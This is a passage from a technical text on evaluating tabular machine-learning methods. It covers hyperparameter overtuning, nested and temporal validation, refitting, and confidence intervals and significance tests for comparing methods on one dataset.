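This affects the ranking because some methods fall further short of their best setting than others. In this model, the shortfall is largest when a method's settings differ in quality by roughly as much as the validation noise. If they differ much less, any choice is close to the best, and if they differ much more, the good ones are easy to identify despite the noise. The shortfall also grows with the number of settings, and is about 40% larger with 200 than with 25.

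Boosted trees and neural networks often use early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving and keeps the best round. Each setting's validation score is then the best of many rounds, so it includes some luck before the settings are compared. Scores for linear models and random forests trained without early stopping are not inflated in this way.

### How often overtuning happens

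Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the setting with the lowest validation error among the first $t$ tried, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the error that a setting would have on unlimited new rows. Overtuning after $t$ settings is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

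The minimum covers every setting that led on validation at some point. Overtuning is positive when the search had a better setting in the lead and replaced it with one that only looked better. To compare datasets, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first setting:

$$\tilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

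If the default configuration has an error of 0.20, one that leads later in the search has 0.15, and the final choice has 0.16, then relative overtuning is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the final choice has an error of 0.21 instead, relative overtuning is 1.2. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the default.

A validation score that is too optimistic is a different problem. If it flatters every setting equally, the search still picks the right one.

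Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for existing searches from seven studies, including the benchmarks by Grinsztajn and colleagues and by McElfresh and colleagues. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, 70% stayed below 0.1, and about 10% exceeded 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting by more than 0.001, because the denominator would be close to zero. One study had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% ended worse than they began.

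Noise in the test rows can inflate these overtuning figures. The true errors are unknown, so the calculation uses errors on finite test sets, and the minimum of several noisy errors tends to be too low. A chance difference between two equally good settings can then be counted as overtuning.

One of the seven studies mostly avoids this problem because its test sets have 5,000 rows. It covers 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on ten binary classification datasets. Schneider and colleagues fitted regressions to these searches, and the next table gives the estimates, with the first two columns converted from logarithms. Test regret is the gap in test error between the chosen setting and the best one tried.

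| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, when present | Test regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost instead of a linear model | × 5.0 | × 14.8 | +0.007 |
| XGBoost instead of a linear model | × 3.8 | × 8.8 | +0.004 |
| MLP instead of a linear model | × 3.3 | × 3.4 | +0.012 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | × 0.75 | × 0.73 | −0.006 |
| 5 repeats of 5-fold instead of one validation set | × 0.62 | × 0.61 | −0.007 |
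| 5,000 rows for training and validation instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 | −0.010 |

The MLP has the largest test regret, but CatBoost has by far the largest relative overtuning, probably because its first setting is already good and even a small loss is large compared with what tuning could gain. The absolute loss matters more for a ranking. By these estimates, imperfect selection gives the MLP about 0.008 more test regret than XGBoost, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. The regressions assume that each change has the same effect in every combination, so the estimates are averages rather than corrections for a particular dataset.

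The method most prone to overtuning differs between studies. In the data from Grinsztajn and colleagues and McElfresh and colleagues, neural networks were overtuned more than boosted trees, which were fairly robust.

Changing the search helps less reliably than using more validation folds. Drawing a fresh validation set for each hyperparameter setting reduced test regret by 0.006 when the metric was ROC AUC and each setting was scored on a single validation set, but it slightly increased overtuning across all conditions. Ending the search early had only a small effect. Reserving extra rows for the final choice can make results worse, because it leaves fewer rows for training and tuning. Julien-Charles Lévesque found that it did so in a study of 118 datasets.

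### Nested cross-validation

The running example uses nested cross-validation, which tunes each method afresh on an inner split within every outer split. The experimenter chooses the settings and builds the final predictor from the training rows alone, then scores it on the test rows. Because those rows played no part in the search, settings that scored well by chance during tuning don't inflate the final score.

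Any other step that learns from the data, such as selecting columns, calibrating probabilities or choosing when to stop training, must also use only the training rows. The chosen settings may differ between outer folds. This is fine because the final average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search, not of any single setting.

Suppose an experimenter skips the inner folds, tries 25 settings on the test set and reports the best. Each test fold in the running example has 20 positives, which gives an AUC a standard error of 0.055. Even if all 25 settings are equally good, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the best score will exceed their true AUC by about 0.048 on average. With 200 settings, this inflation rises to 0.068. An untuned foundation model's score isn't inflated this way, so the ranking partly reflects how many settings the experimenter tried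 for each method. Choosing one setting by its average over all three test folds reduces the inflation for 25 settings to about 0.028, which is still larger than many real gaps between methods.

The winner's validation score has the same flaw, which is why only the score on the outer test set belongs in the comparison.

Even with nesting, a ranking of tuned methods applies only to a particular tuning budget. Zabërgja and colleagues compared methods after trying 30 and 100 hyperparameter settings. After 30, CatBoost ranked ahead of ResNet, an MLP with shortcuts between layers, in line with the earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues, which used at most 30 settings. After 100, ResNet had a slightly better average rank than CatBoost. The difference was not significant, but the neural networks clearly needed more settings to approach their best results.

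### One validation set or several folds

Nine of the 13 earlier benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues reviewed tuned their methods on a single validation set. TabArena uses eight inner folds and saves each fold's results, so Erickson and colleagues could work out how its leaderboard would have looked with a single set. All the models would have scored much worse, and the ranking would have favoured models that already use ensembling.

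This bias probably comes from the final predictor. With eight inner folds, TabArena averages the eight fitted models, while a single validation set leaves only one. A network like TabM already averages many predictions internally, so losing the eight-model average hurts it less than it hurts an ordinary MLP.

Compared with a single validation set, eight folds make the choice of setting less noisy, average more models, and let every row contribute to fitting. The comparison is good evidence that a single validation set misrepresents what the methods can do, but because all three things change together, it can't show how much of the damage is due to overtuning. The searches with 5,000 test rows isolate the choice of setting better, because their final model was always refitted on all the training rows. In those searches, 5-fold cross-validation still reduced test regret by 0.006, and repeating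 it five times brought the reduction to 0.007.

BeyondArena uses five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation for its smallest datasets. To check this choice, Purucker and colleagues compared it with 8-fold cross-validation for a linear model, ExtraTrees, LightGBM and RealMLP. They used i.i.d. datasets with at most 500 training rows and 100 columns, and ran three outer folds per dataset. Repeated 5-fold cross-validation gave better test results for all four models, and RealMLP gained the most. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.93, so about one pair in 28 changed order.

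Purucker and colleagues link RealMLP's gain to overtuning, since RealMLP was also the most overtuned model in TabArena. Averaging may explain part of the gain too. Five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation produce 25 models to average, instead of the eight from 8-fold cross-validation, though each one trains on 80% of the rows instead of 87.5%. Neural networks vary from one training run to the next, so RealMLP could benefit from the extra models even if both schemes chose the same settings.

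The high tau also does not reflect how foundation models compare with conventional methods, because the experiment excluded foundation models, which BeyondArena does not tune. This comparison is the one most likely to change, since a poor inner split lowers the scores of conventional methods but not those of foundation models. A benchmark that tunes on too few validation rows can therefore exaggerate the lead of foundation models while barely changing the order of the conventional methods.

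### Refitting on the validation rows

After the search, the experimenter can refit by training a new model with the chosen settings on all the training rows, including those used for validation. With a single validation set, skipping this step means the final model never trains on the validation rows. Zabërgja and colleagues refit every method and criticise McElfresh and colleagues for not doing so.

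A later version of the study by Zabërgja and colleagues reports gains from refitting. *Beyond IID* points out that the study compared the refitted models with a single model that trained on a fixed 70% of the training rows and used the other 30% for tuning. The refitted models therefore had more training data and a different validation scheme. The result is a good reason to train on the validation rows too, but it doesn't settle whether refitting is better than averaging the models from cross-validation.

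Holzmüller and colleagues compared those two options more directly, using RealMLP and LightGBM with fixed hyperparameters. For RealMLP, averaging five models from cross-validation was better than refitting one model, but for LightGBM it was not consistently better. A benchmark that refits one model per method could therefore put RealMLP at a disadvantage. Refitting five models and averaging them was mostly better than averaging the five from cross-validation, though nobody knows whether this would hold with a full hyperparameter search on each dataset.

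Refitting also leaves no validation rows for early stopping, so the experimenter has to carry over the number of training rounds from the search. TabArena and BeyondArena avoid this by averaging the fold models instead of refitting.

### Validation on temporal data

Experiments have given conflicting results on how to choose validation rows when the test rows come later in time. Suppose a bank trains a model on 1 October to use from October to December. The obvious validation split copies the test split by training on data up to June and validating on July to September. Rubachev and colleagues split the TabReD datasets this way when they compared temporal with random splits.

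Cai and Ye got better results on TabReD's later test rows with random validation than with temporal validation, and they tested two explanations. One is training lag, in which the bank's model never trains on July to September, the months most like the test period. The other is validation bias, in which the bank chooses settings that work up to three months beyond the training data, although the test period is three to six months beyond it.

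To isolate training lag, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test rows fixed and moved the training rows closer to the test period. MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM improved by 1.62% on average, and the retrieval-based ModernNCA gained the most, at 2.19%. To isolate validation bias, they kept the training and test rows fixed and moved the validation period so that its distance from the training rows more nearly matched the test period's. The average gain was 0.59%.

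The evidence on training lag, the time between the training rows and the test period, depends heavily on one dataset. In Cai and Ye's detailed results, the Moscow house price dataset accounts for about three quarters of the average gain from shortening the lag. On the weather data, all three methods did slightly worse with a shorter lag.

The finding that retrieval-based methods gain most from random validation also depends on leaving the largest and smallest changes across the eight datasets out of the average. In the plain average, the ordinary MLP gained 4.3%, compared with 2.5% for ModernNCA and 2.0% for TabR. But the MLP's figure is unreliable because its AUC on the loan default data was 0.47 with temporal validation, which is worse than guessing.

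Cai and Ye then proposed a temporal split that validates on the oldest rows and trains on the rest, up to the test period. For the bank, this would mean training on data up to the end of September. Across 11 methods, this split improved performance over TabReD's split by 2.18%, and random validation improved it by 2.17%. The advantage of random validation therefore seems to come mainly from letting the model train on recent rows, which a temporal split can do too.

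Purucker and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared temporal and grouped inner splits with random ones, using a linear model, ExtraTrees and LightGBM on one outer split per dataset. The temporal and grouped splits gave better test results in almost all cases. The linear model and LightGBM gained significantly, while ExtraTrees hardly changed. They report a tau of 1.00 between the rankings, but also that a tuned and ensembled ExtraTrees beats a default LightGBM only with random inner splits.

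Much of the disagreement comes from a difference between the two temporal splits. BeyondArena divides the training period into intervals and uses each one in turn as a validation fold. With eight intervals, seven of the eight fold models train on the most recent interval, and the final predictor averages all eight models. BeyondArena's temporal split therefore has little of the training lag that hurt performance on TabReD's.

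The choice of methods may explain some of the rest. In Cai and Ye's results, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM did about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better with the new temporal split than with random validation. Two neural networks, the plain MLP and FT-Transformer, did better with random validation. Purucker and colleagues tested no neural networks, so their result fits this pattern. Different datasets are a less likely explanation, since seven of TabReD's eight are also among BeyondArena's temporal tasks.

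The reconciliation is still tentative. Purucker and colleagues pooled temporal and grouped data, so grouped datasets may have produced much of the gain. Random inner splits are a poor choice for grouped data because, like random outer splits, they reward settings that help a model recognise groups it has already seen. Nobody has compared interval folds with random folds for neural networks on temporal data alone, and Purucker and colleagues regard the best validation method for temporal and grouped data as an open question.

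The choice of validation scheme can change which method ranks first. With random validation, TabM had the best average rank of Cai and Ye's 11 methods, at 2.8, ahead of XGBoost and CatBoost at 3.1. With the new temporal split, CatBoost led at 2.1 and TabM fell to third at 4.0. The two schemes produced almost the same average improvement, and eight datasets are too few to rule out chance. Until better evidence exists, an experimenter with temporal data can tune every method with interval folds, train the final models on data that includes the latest rows, and check whether the top-ranked method changes under random validation.

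## Confidence intervals and tests on one dataset

Running the outer splits gives a list of paired differences between any two methods, and their average usually favours one of them. A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit these results. Its coverage is how often it would contain the true gap if the whole study were repeated many times on fresh data. A gap is significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. A test's false-positive rate is how often it gives a significant result when the two methods are equally good.

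Several popular methods for computing these intervals from repeated splits produce intervals whose coverage is far below the nominal level. The reasons depend partly on which gap the interval is meant to contain.

### Which gap the interval is about

A hospital choosing between two trained models needs to know which will do better on its next patients, whereas a researcher ranking methods needs to know which method produces better models on average across training sets of the same size drawn from the same population. The answers can differ because a method that is better on average can still produce the worse model when the training set is unlucky.

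Cross-validation mostly estimates a method's average error across training sets, rather than the error of the model fitted to one particular set. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved an extreme version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors. For given feature values, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The estimate depends only on the residuals (the parts of the labels that the model doesn't fit), which in this setting carry no information about how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same features and fresh labels would therefore be just as informative about the first model's error. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate did track the fitted model's error, but only weakly.

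In practice, the same interval often works for both targets. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, tested 13 kinds of interval and found similar coverage for the two. They warn that the targets can still differ substantially for flexible methods such as random forests on data with many columns.

A ranking of methods compares their average performance over possible training sets, so the interval has to account for random variation in both the training and test rows. It also applies only to the training size used. With 3-fold cross-validation on 600 patients, the interval describes methods trained on 400 patients. If one method gains more than the other from the remaining 200, the gap between the final models trained on all 600 will be different, and widening the interval is not the right way to account for that.

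### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

The simplest case is comparing two trained models on one test set. Because the models are fixed, the only randomness comes from which rows are in the test set.

McNemar's test compares their accuracy. The experimenter counts the rows that only model A gets right, $n_A$, and the rows that only model B gets right, $n_B$, and ignores all the others. If the models are equally accurate, each of the counted rows is equally likely to favour either one, like a toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that $n_A + n_B$ fair tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the actual counts. For large counts, the experimenter can instead calculate

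$$\frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

and call the gap significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

In the earlier example, the two models disagree on 10% of 200 test rows, so the test uses only those 20 rows. If model A is right on 14 of them and model B on 6, the p-value is 0.12. At 15 to 5, it is 0.04. Model A therefore needs a lead of 10 rows, or 5 percentage points of accuracy, for the gap to be significant at the 0.05 level.

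McNemar's test doesn't work for ROC AUC, log-loss or RMSE. The paired bootstrap does, and it needs only the saved predictions:

1. Draw as many rows from the test set as it contains, with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. For ROC AUC, draw the positives and negatives separately to keep their numbers fixed.
2. Score both models on the drawn rows and record the gap.
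3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

A bootstrap comparison must score both models on the same resample of the test rows. With separate resamples, the effects of rows that are hard for both models would no longer cancel out, and the confidence interval for the difference in scores would be too wide. When one class is rare, the interval can instead be too narrow. If a test fold has 20 positives and none is unusual, no resample will contain an unusual positive, so the interval is likely to understate the uncertainty.

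Neither procedure retrains any model, so neither accounts for random variation in the training rows. The contribution this leaves out of the variance depends on the method and the metric. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) calculated it for a model that predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. When they scored the model's probabilities by squared error, refitting accounted for 45% of the main part of the variance of the cross-validated score. In other cases the contribution can be close to zero, or even negative, and leaving out a negative contribution overstates the uncertainty.

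### Resampling groups and blocks of time

The bootstrap above treats rows as independent. If the test set has ten visits from each of 20 patients, the experimenter should instead draw 20 patients with replacement and include all ten visits each time a patient is drawn. Each resample then preserves the dependence between a patient's visits. The experimenter should resample the same unit that the grouped split holds out.

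The bootstrap is unreliable with very few groups. Five hospitals allow only 126 different resamples, and the spread of the resampled averages understates the uncertainty. If the gaps at the hospitals are normally distributed and the hospitals count equally, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval covers the true average gap only about 85% of the time. An ordinary t interval calculated from the five hospital gaps is better, because it multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96. This interval assumes that results at different hospitals are roughly independent, which holds best when the same trained models are tested at all five. If each hospital is held out in turn, the training sets overlap and the interval is only approximate.

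Rows from neighbouring dates need similar treatment. Suppose a bank tests two models on the 13 weeks from October to December. It can cut the quarter into overlapping two-week blocks, draw blocks at random until they fill 13 weeks, and calculate the gap between the models on the combined rows. The blocks should be longer than the time over which the gaps stay correlated, because shorter blocks break up the dependence and make the interval too narrow. Very long blocks leave few to draw from, so it helps to try several lengths and see how much the interval changes.

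Resampling weeks within one quarter doesn't measure how the gap varies between quarters, so the bank needs several test periods. If six quarterly tests give an average gap of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.012, the standard error is 0.0049 and the t multiplier for six values is 2.57. The 95% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.023, but this is probably too narrow because neighbouring quarters resemble each other.

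A confidence interval calculated from past data does not account for kinds of change absent from that data. If all six quarters fall in a boom, every resample contains only boom quarters. The interval then describes how the methods would compare in another boom quarter, and the bank has to judge separately whether next quarter will be one.

### Why the ordinary t-test fails on repeated splits

Repeated cross-validation gives many gaps, and the obvious calculation is a paired t-test, which divides the average gap $\bar d$ by $S/\sqrt{J}$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ gaps. This formula assumes the gaps are independent, but in 10 repeats of 3-fold cross-validation, every patient is in ten test sets, and two training sets from different repeats share about two thirds of their patients.

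A single round of cross-validation avoids shared test rows, but its results still depend on each other. Let $e_i$ be the error on row $i$ when its fold is held out, or the difference between two methods' errors on that row. With $n$ rows in $K$ folds of $m$ rows each, Bates and colleagues give the variance of the average error as

$$\frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}.$$

Here $a_1$ is the variance of one row's error, $a_2$ is the covariance between two rows in the same fold, and $a_3$ is the covariance between two rows in different folds. Rows in the same fold are scored by the same model, so a poor model raises the error on all of them. When two rows are in different folds, each helps train the model that scores the other. The usual formula keeps only the first term, so it underestimates the variance when both covariances are positive, as they typically are for a single method's errors.

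Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator that uses the errors from one run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for the variance under every distribution of the data. So we can't, in general, estimate $a_2$ and $a_3$ from the data and add the missing terms.

The run provides squared errors, products of errors from the same fold, and products of errors from different folds. If $\mu$ is the true mean error, the averages of these three quantities have expected values $a_1 + \mu^2$, $a_2 + \mu^2$ and $a_3 + \mu^2$. Recovering the variance requires combining the averages with the weights in the formula above. Those weights add up to 1, so the result exceeds the variance by $\mu^2$ in expectation. The $\mu^2$ would cancel only if the weights added up to 0, and it can't be subtracted afterward because $\mu$ is unknown.

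The theorem still allows estimators with a small bias, estimators that rely on extra assumptions, and estimators that fit more models.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's correction relies on their assumption that the correlation between splits equals the share of rows in the test set. As the variance floor implies, the average of $J$ gaps with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$ has variance $s^2(r + (1-r)/J)$. The experimenter doesn't observe $s$, though. Luck that affects all the splits moves every gap by the same amount and does not show up as spread, so $S^2$ is on average only $s^2(1-r)$. Substituting this gives

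$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx S^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right).$$

When $r$ is the test share, the ratio $r/(1-r)$ is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows, and the corrected statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{S\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

Suppose 10 repeats of 3-fold cross-validation on the 600 patients give an average gap of 0.010 in ROC AUC, with a standard deviation of 0.025 over the 30 splits.

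| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor multiplying $S^2$ | 1/30 = 0.033 | 1/30 + 200/400 = 0.533 |
| Standard error | 0.0046 | 0.0183 |
| t | 2.19 | 0.55 |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 95% interval | 0.001 to 0.019 | −0.027 to 0.047 |

The corrected standard error is four times as large, so a result that looked significant is now compatible with a sizeable lead for either method. Extra repeats make the two tests disagree more. With the 60 splits that *Beyond IID* prescribes for this dataset, and the same average and standard deviation, the ordinary t would rise to 3.10 and the corrected t only to 0.56.

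If the correlation is 1/3, the ordinary test on 30 splits has a false-positive rate of about 61% instead of 5%. If the correlation is 1/6, the rate is still about 44%.

The correction is an approximation. O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples it is exact to first order if a method trains by minimising the same loss that the experimenter reports, because the effects of refitting then vanish. Otherwise the corrected standard error can be too large or too small. Their argument for matched losses doesn't extend to ROC AUC, the metric in this example.

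In the example, the conclusion hardly depends on this. With $r = 1/6$, the corrected t would be 0.83. The gap would reach significance only if the correlation were below about 0.005, which is implausible when every patient is in ten test sets. Nadeau and Bengio also assumed independent random splits, whereas the three folds of one repeat never share test rows. If retraining doesn't change which patients a method gets right, this difference makes the corrected standard error about 5% too large.

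Some papers average the folds within each repeat and use the standard deviation of the ten averages as an error bar. This is worse than the ordinary t-test. As O'Connell and Speiser point out, the spread between repeats measures only the noise from dividing the same rows in different ways. It leaves out the usually larger noise from sampling the rows in the first place.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

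Thomas Dietterich took a different route in 1998, after finding that t-tests on repeated random splits produced too many false positives. The 5×2 test runs 2-fold cross-validation five times. Let $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ be the gaps on the two halves in repeat $i$, and $\bar d_i$ their average. The statistic is

$$t = \frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i^2}}, \qquad s_i^2 = (d_{i1} - \bar d_i)^2 + (d_{i2} - \bar d_i)^2.$$

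The experimenter compares the test statistic with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so its absolute value must exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level. The two halves of each repeat share no training rows and no test rows, which reduces the dependence between their results.

The test has other weaknesses. Its numerator is a single gap from the first half of the first repeat, so it is noisier than an average over all the patients, and relabelling the halves can change the result. Each model trains on only 300 of the 600 patients, which can favour methods that do well with little data. The denominator still combines five repeats on the same rows, and the test has no proof of correctness.

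### Intervals from a single round of cross-validation

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, give an interval that does have a proof and costs no extra fits. After one round of k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter has one paired difference in loss for each of the $n$ rows. The 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

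where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these $n$ differences.

This is the usual formula that ignores $a_2$ and $a_3$, but the interval is now for the average true gap between the models fitted in this particular round, so luck in the training rows does not count as an error. The proof is for large samples and requires stability, which roughly means that replacing one training row must have very little effect on how the losses vary from one test row to another.

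The same calculation can fail badly when it is used to estimate the average error over training sets, or when the sample is small. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 rows with 1,000 columns, only four of which affected the label, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

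*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) shows that the confidence interval can work for each of two methods and still fail for the difference between them. The paper compares two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a linear model with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

The interval assumes that $n\gamma/\sigma^2$ goes to zero as the training size $n$ grows, where $\gamma$ measures how much replacing one training row changes the losses and $\sigma^2$ is how much the expected loss varies between test rows. For one Lasso, $\sigma^2$ converges to a positive value and the ratio goes to zero. For the difference between two similar Lassos, the losses nearly cancel and $\sigma^2$ shrinks like $1/n^2$. In the simulations, $\gamma$ shrinks only slightly faster, like $1/n^{2.5}$, so the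 ratio grows like $\sqrt n$. More training data therefore doesn't help, and the intervals were still too narrow with 90,000 training rows.

This does not happen in every comparison. Two versions of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, passed the test, and so did a close relative of the Lasso when every feature had a real effect. Nobody has established whether boosted trees or neural networks pass. The risk is presumably greatest when comparing two variants of one method, such as the same network with slightly different settings, and papers also report the smallest gains in those comparisons.

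Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative. If $[L_A, U_A]$ and $[L_B, U_B]$ are valid 97.5% intervals for the two methods' errors, then $[L_A - U_B,\; U_A - L_B]$ covers the gap at least 95% of the time in large samples. This interval is wider than a paired one because it ignores that both methods were tested on the same rows. For two methods with 85% accuracy that disagree on 10% of 600 rows, the margin of error would be 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the paired interval.

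### Nested cross-validation intervals

Bates and colleagues estimate the missing variance by fitting more models. They call the procedure nested cross-validation, but its purpose differs from that of the nesting used for tuning. In each step, the experimenter sets one fold aside and runs cross-validation on the remaining $K-1$ folds to estimate the error. The experimenter then trains a model on all of those folds and checks the estimate against the model's average error on the fold that was set aside.

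The squared difference between the estimate and the check reflects both the error of the cross-validation estimate, which is the quantity of interest, and the noise in the check. The check uses fresh rows and a fixed model, so its noise is easy to calculate and subtract. Averaging the result over all folds and many reshuffles gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation, and the square root of this estimate replaces the standard error.

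In the simulations by Bates and colleagues, this brought the miss rate of 90% intervals close to the intended 10%. With 100 rows and 20 columns, the rate fell from 18% to 8%, and the intervals were 1.23 times as wide. With 90 rows and 1,000 correlated columns, it fell from 30% to 13%, and the intervals were 1.8 times as wide. These figures are for the error of one fitted model. Bates and colleagues did not test the method on the difference in error between two models.

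### How the intervals perform in simulations

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. They used 19 sources of tabular data, one a large physics dataset and the rest simulated, because measuring coverage takes hundreds of separate datasets from the same source. For most combinations of source, dataset size (100 to 10,000 rows) and learning method, they drew 500 datasets, calculated the intervals on each, and found the true error from 100,000 further rows. The experiments took more than 135 years of sequential computing time.

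The next table lists the computation required by each method discussed here, along with its results. It also includes Nadeau and Bengio's conservative z interval. Its variance estimate comes from repeatedly cutting the dataset in half, running random splits within each half, and measuring how much the two halves' results differ. These results are independent because the halves share no rows, but the interval is too wide because each half has only half the data.

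| Interval | Model fits | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One split, 90% for training | 1 | About 91% on average, with wide intervals |
| Bayle and colleagues, 10 folds | 10 | Somewhat too low, and worst for decision trees |
| 5×2 | 10 | Reaches 95% only from about 5,000 rows, and falls well below it for random forests |
| Corrected t, 25 random splits | 25 | Close to 95%, the best choice on larger data |
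| Conservative z, 10 halvings | 105 | Marginally better than the corrected t, but wider |
| Conservative z, 25 halvings | 510 | Close to 95% on 100 and 500 rows |
| Nested cross-validation, 25 repeats of 5 folds | 625 | Close to 95% on 100 and 500 rows |

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation or the conservative z interval for datasets of up to about 100 rows, and the corrected t for larger ones. Five of the 13 methods retrained or re-evaluated the model on bootstrap samples. None of these five was among the final recommendations, and one needed more than 30,000 fits on 500 rows.

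At 625 tuning fits per split, as in the running example, the corrected t needs about 16,000 fits per method and nested cross-validation needs about 390,000. A benchmark that already repeats its splits can calculate the corrected t from its existing scores without fitting more models.

The corrected t did well only when each split used 90% of the rows for training. With 80% or 70%, coverage was worse, because a model trained on fewer rows has a larger error than the final model, so the interval is centred too high. This is not direct evidence against using the correction with 3-fold cross-validation to rank methods. Both methods lose training rows, so much of the increase cancels when their errors are subtracted, and the ranking may be about methods trained on that many rows anyway. But nobody has yet confirmed the correction's coverage in the setting where tabular benchmarks would use it.

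The study has other gaps. It measured the error of one learning method at a time, only on i.i.d. data, and excluded ROC AUC. On three datasets with extreme outliers or highly correlated columns, every interval did poorly with squared error, and using error measures that limit the influence of single rows helped considerably. The study tested tuned XGBoost and neural networks only in a second stage, with three kinds of interval, and tested the neural network only on 5,000 rows. In that stage, a low-compute version of nested cross-validation with three repeats did markedly worse than the corrected t interval. None of the 13 interval methods explicitly allows for randomness in training, such as in the starting weights.

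Nested cross-validation and the interval by Bayle and colleagues also can't be used with ROC AUC, because they need a separate loss for each row. The corrected t and the conservative z interval need only the score from each split. The corrected t is therefore the most practical option on a two-class dataset of a few hundred rows, although its 95% level is only approximate.

### Overlapping intervals and non-significant gaps

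Many papers report a separate interval for each method and treat two methods as tied if their intervals overlap. Suppose method A is right on 86% of 2,000 test rows and method B on 84%. Their 95% intervals run from 84.5% to 87.5% and from 82.4% to 85.6%, so they overlap. But if exactly one method is right on 200 of the rows, A on 120 and B on 80, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.005, and the paired interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

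Requiring that two methods' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the test sets are independent. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level. Testing both methods on the same rows usually lowers the threshold further, because an easy or hard sample tends to shift both scores in the same direction, and that shared shift cancels in the gap. The separate intervals don't show how much cancels, so a paper that compares methods should report a confidence interval for the gap.

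A non-significant gap is not evidence that two methods perform equally well either. In the worked example, the corrected interval ran from −0.027 to 0.047, so the data are consistent with a true lead of 0.04 for method A, which would matter to most users. The study was too small to distinguish a lead of that size from no difference.

To show that two methods are practically equal, the experimenter must state beforehand which gaps are too small to matter. If the hospital would not change methods for a gap of less than 0.01 in ROC AUC, the region of practical equivalence runs from −0.01 to 0.01. The methods are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside this region. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the region. With 600 patients, the 90% interval is 0.062 wide, while the region is only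 0.02 wide. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, the hospital would need about 5,800 patients for the interval to fit inside the region.

The Bayesian correlated t-test, which Giorgio Corani and Alessio Benavoli introduced in 2015, uses the same region but reports probabilities. It starts with no preference between possible gaps and uses Nadeau and Bengio's assumption about the correlation, which gives a t distribution centred on the average gap, with the corrected standard error as its scale. For the worked example, it gives a 50% probability that A is better by more than 0.01, 36% that the methods are practically equivalent and 14% that B is better by more than 0.01. These probabilities are easier to act on than a p-value of 0.59, and the test can support equivalence when there is enough data. However, it is no more reliable than the corrected t-test, because both depend on the same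 guess about the correlation.

The region is also useful on very large test sets, where even very small gaps become significant. With 250,000 independent test rows and 10% disagreement, a gap of 0.13 percentage points in accuracy is significant, but few users would care about it. In *Position*, Oh (2026) likewise argues that a claim of superiority needs a meaningful effect size, and cites a threshold from Bouthillier and colleagues, who would call a method better only if it wins at least 75% of comparisons. In the worked example, A wins about 66% of the splits if the gaps are roughly normal. Adding splits does not by itself raise this share, as it does the ordinary t, but the share still depends on the same 600 patients.

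These tests all assume that one pair of methods was chosen in advance. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce about two false positives on average. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. On a dataset with a few hundred rows, differences between good methods will rarely be significant after this correction.

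## Combining results from many datasets into a ranking

A benchmark can pool the evidence from many datasets that are each too small to separate two good methods. Let $d_i$ be the paired difference between two methods on dataset $i$, averaged over its outer splits, and write it as

$$d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i.$$

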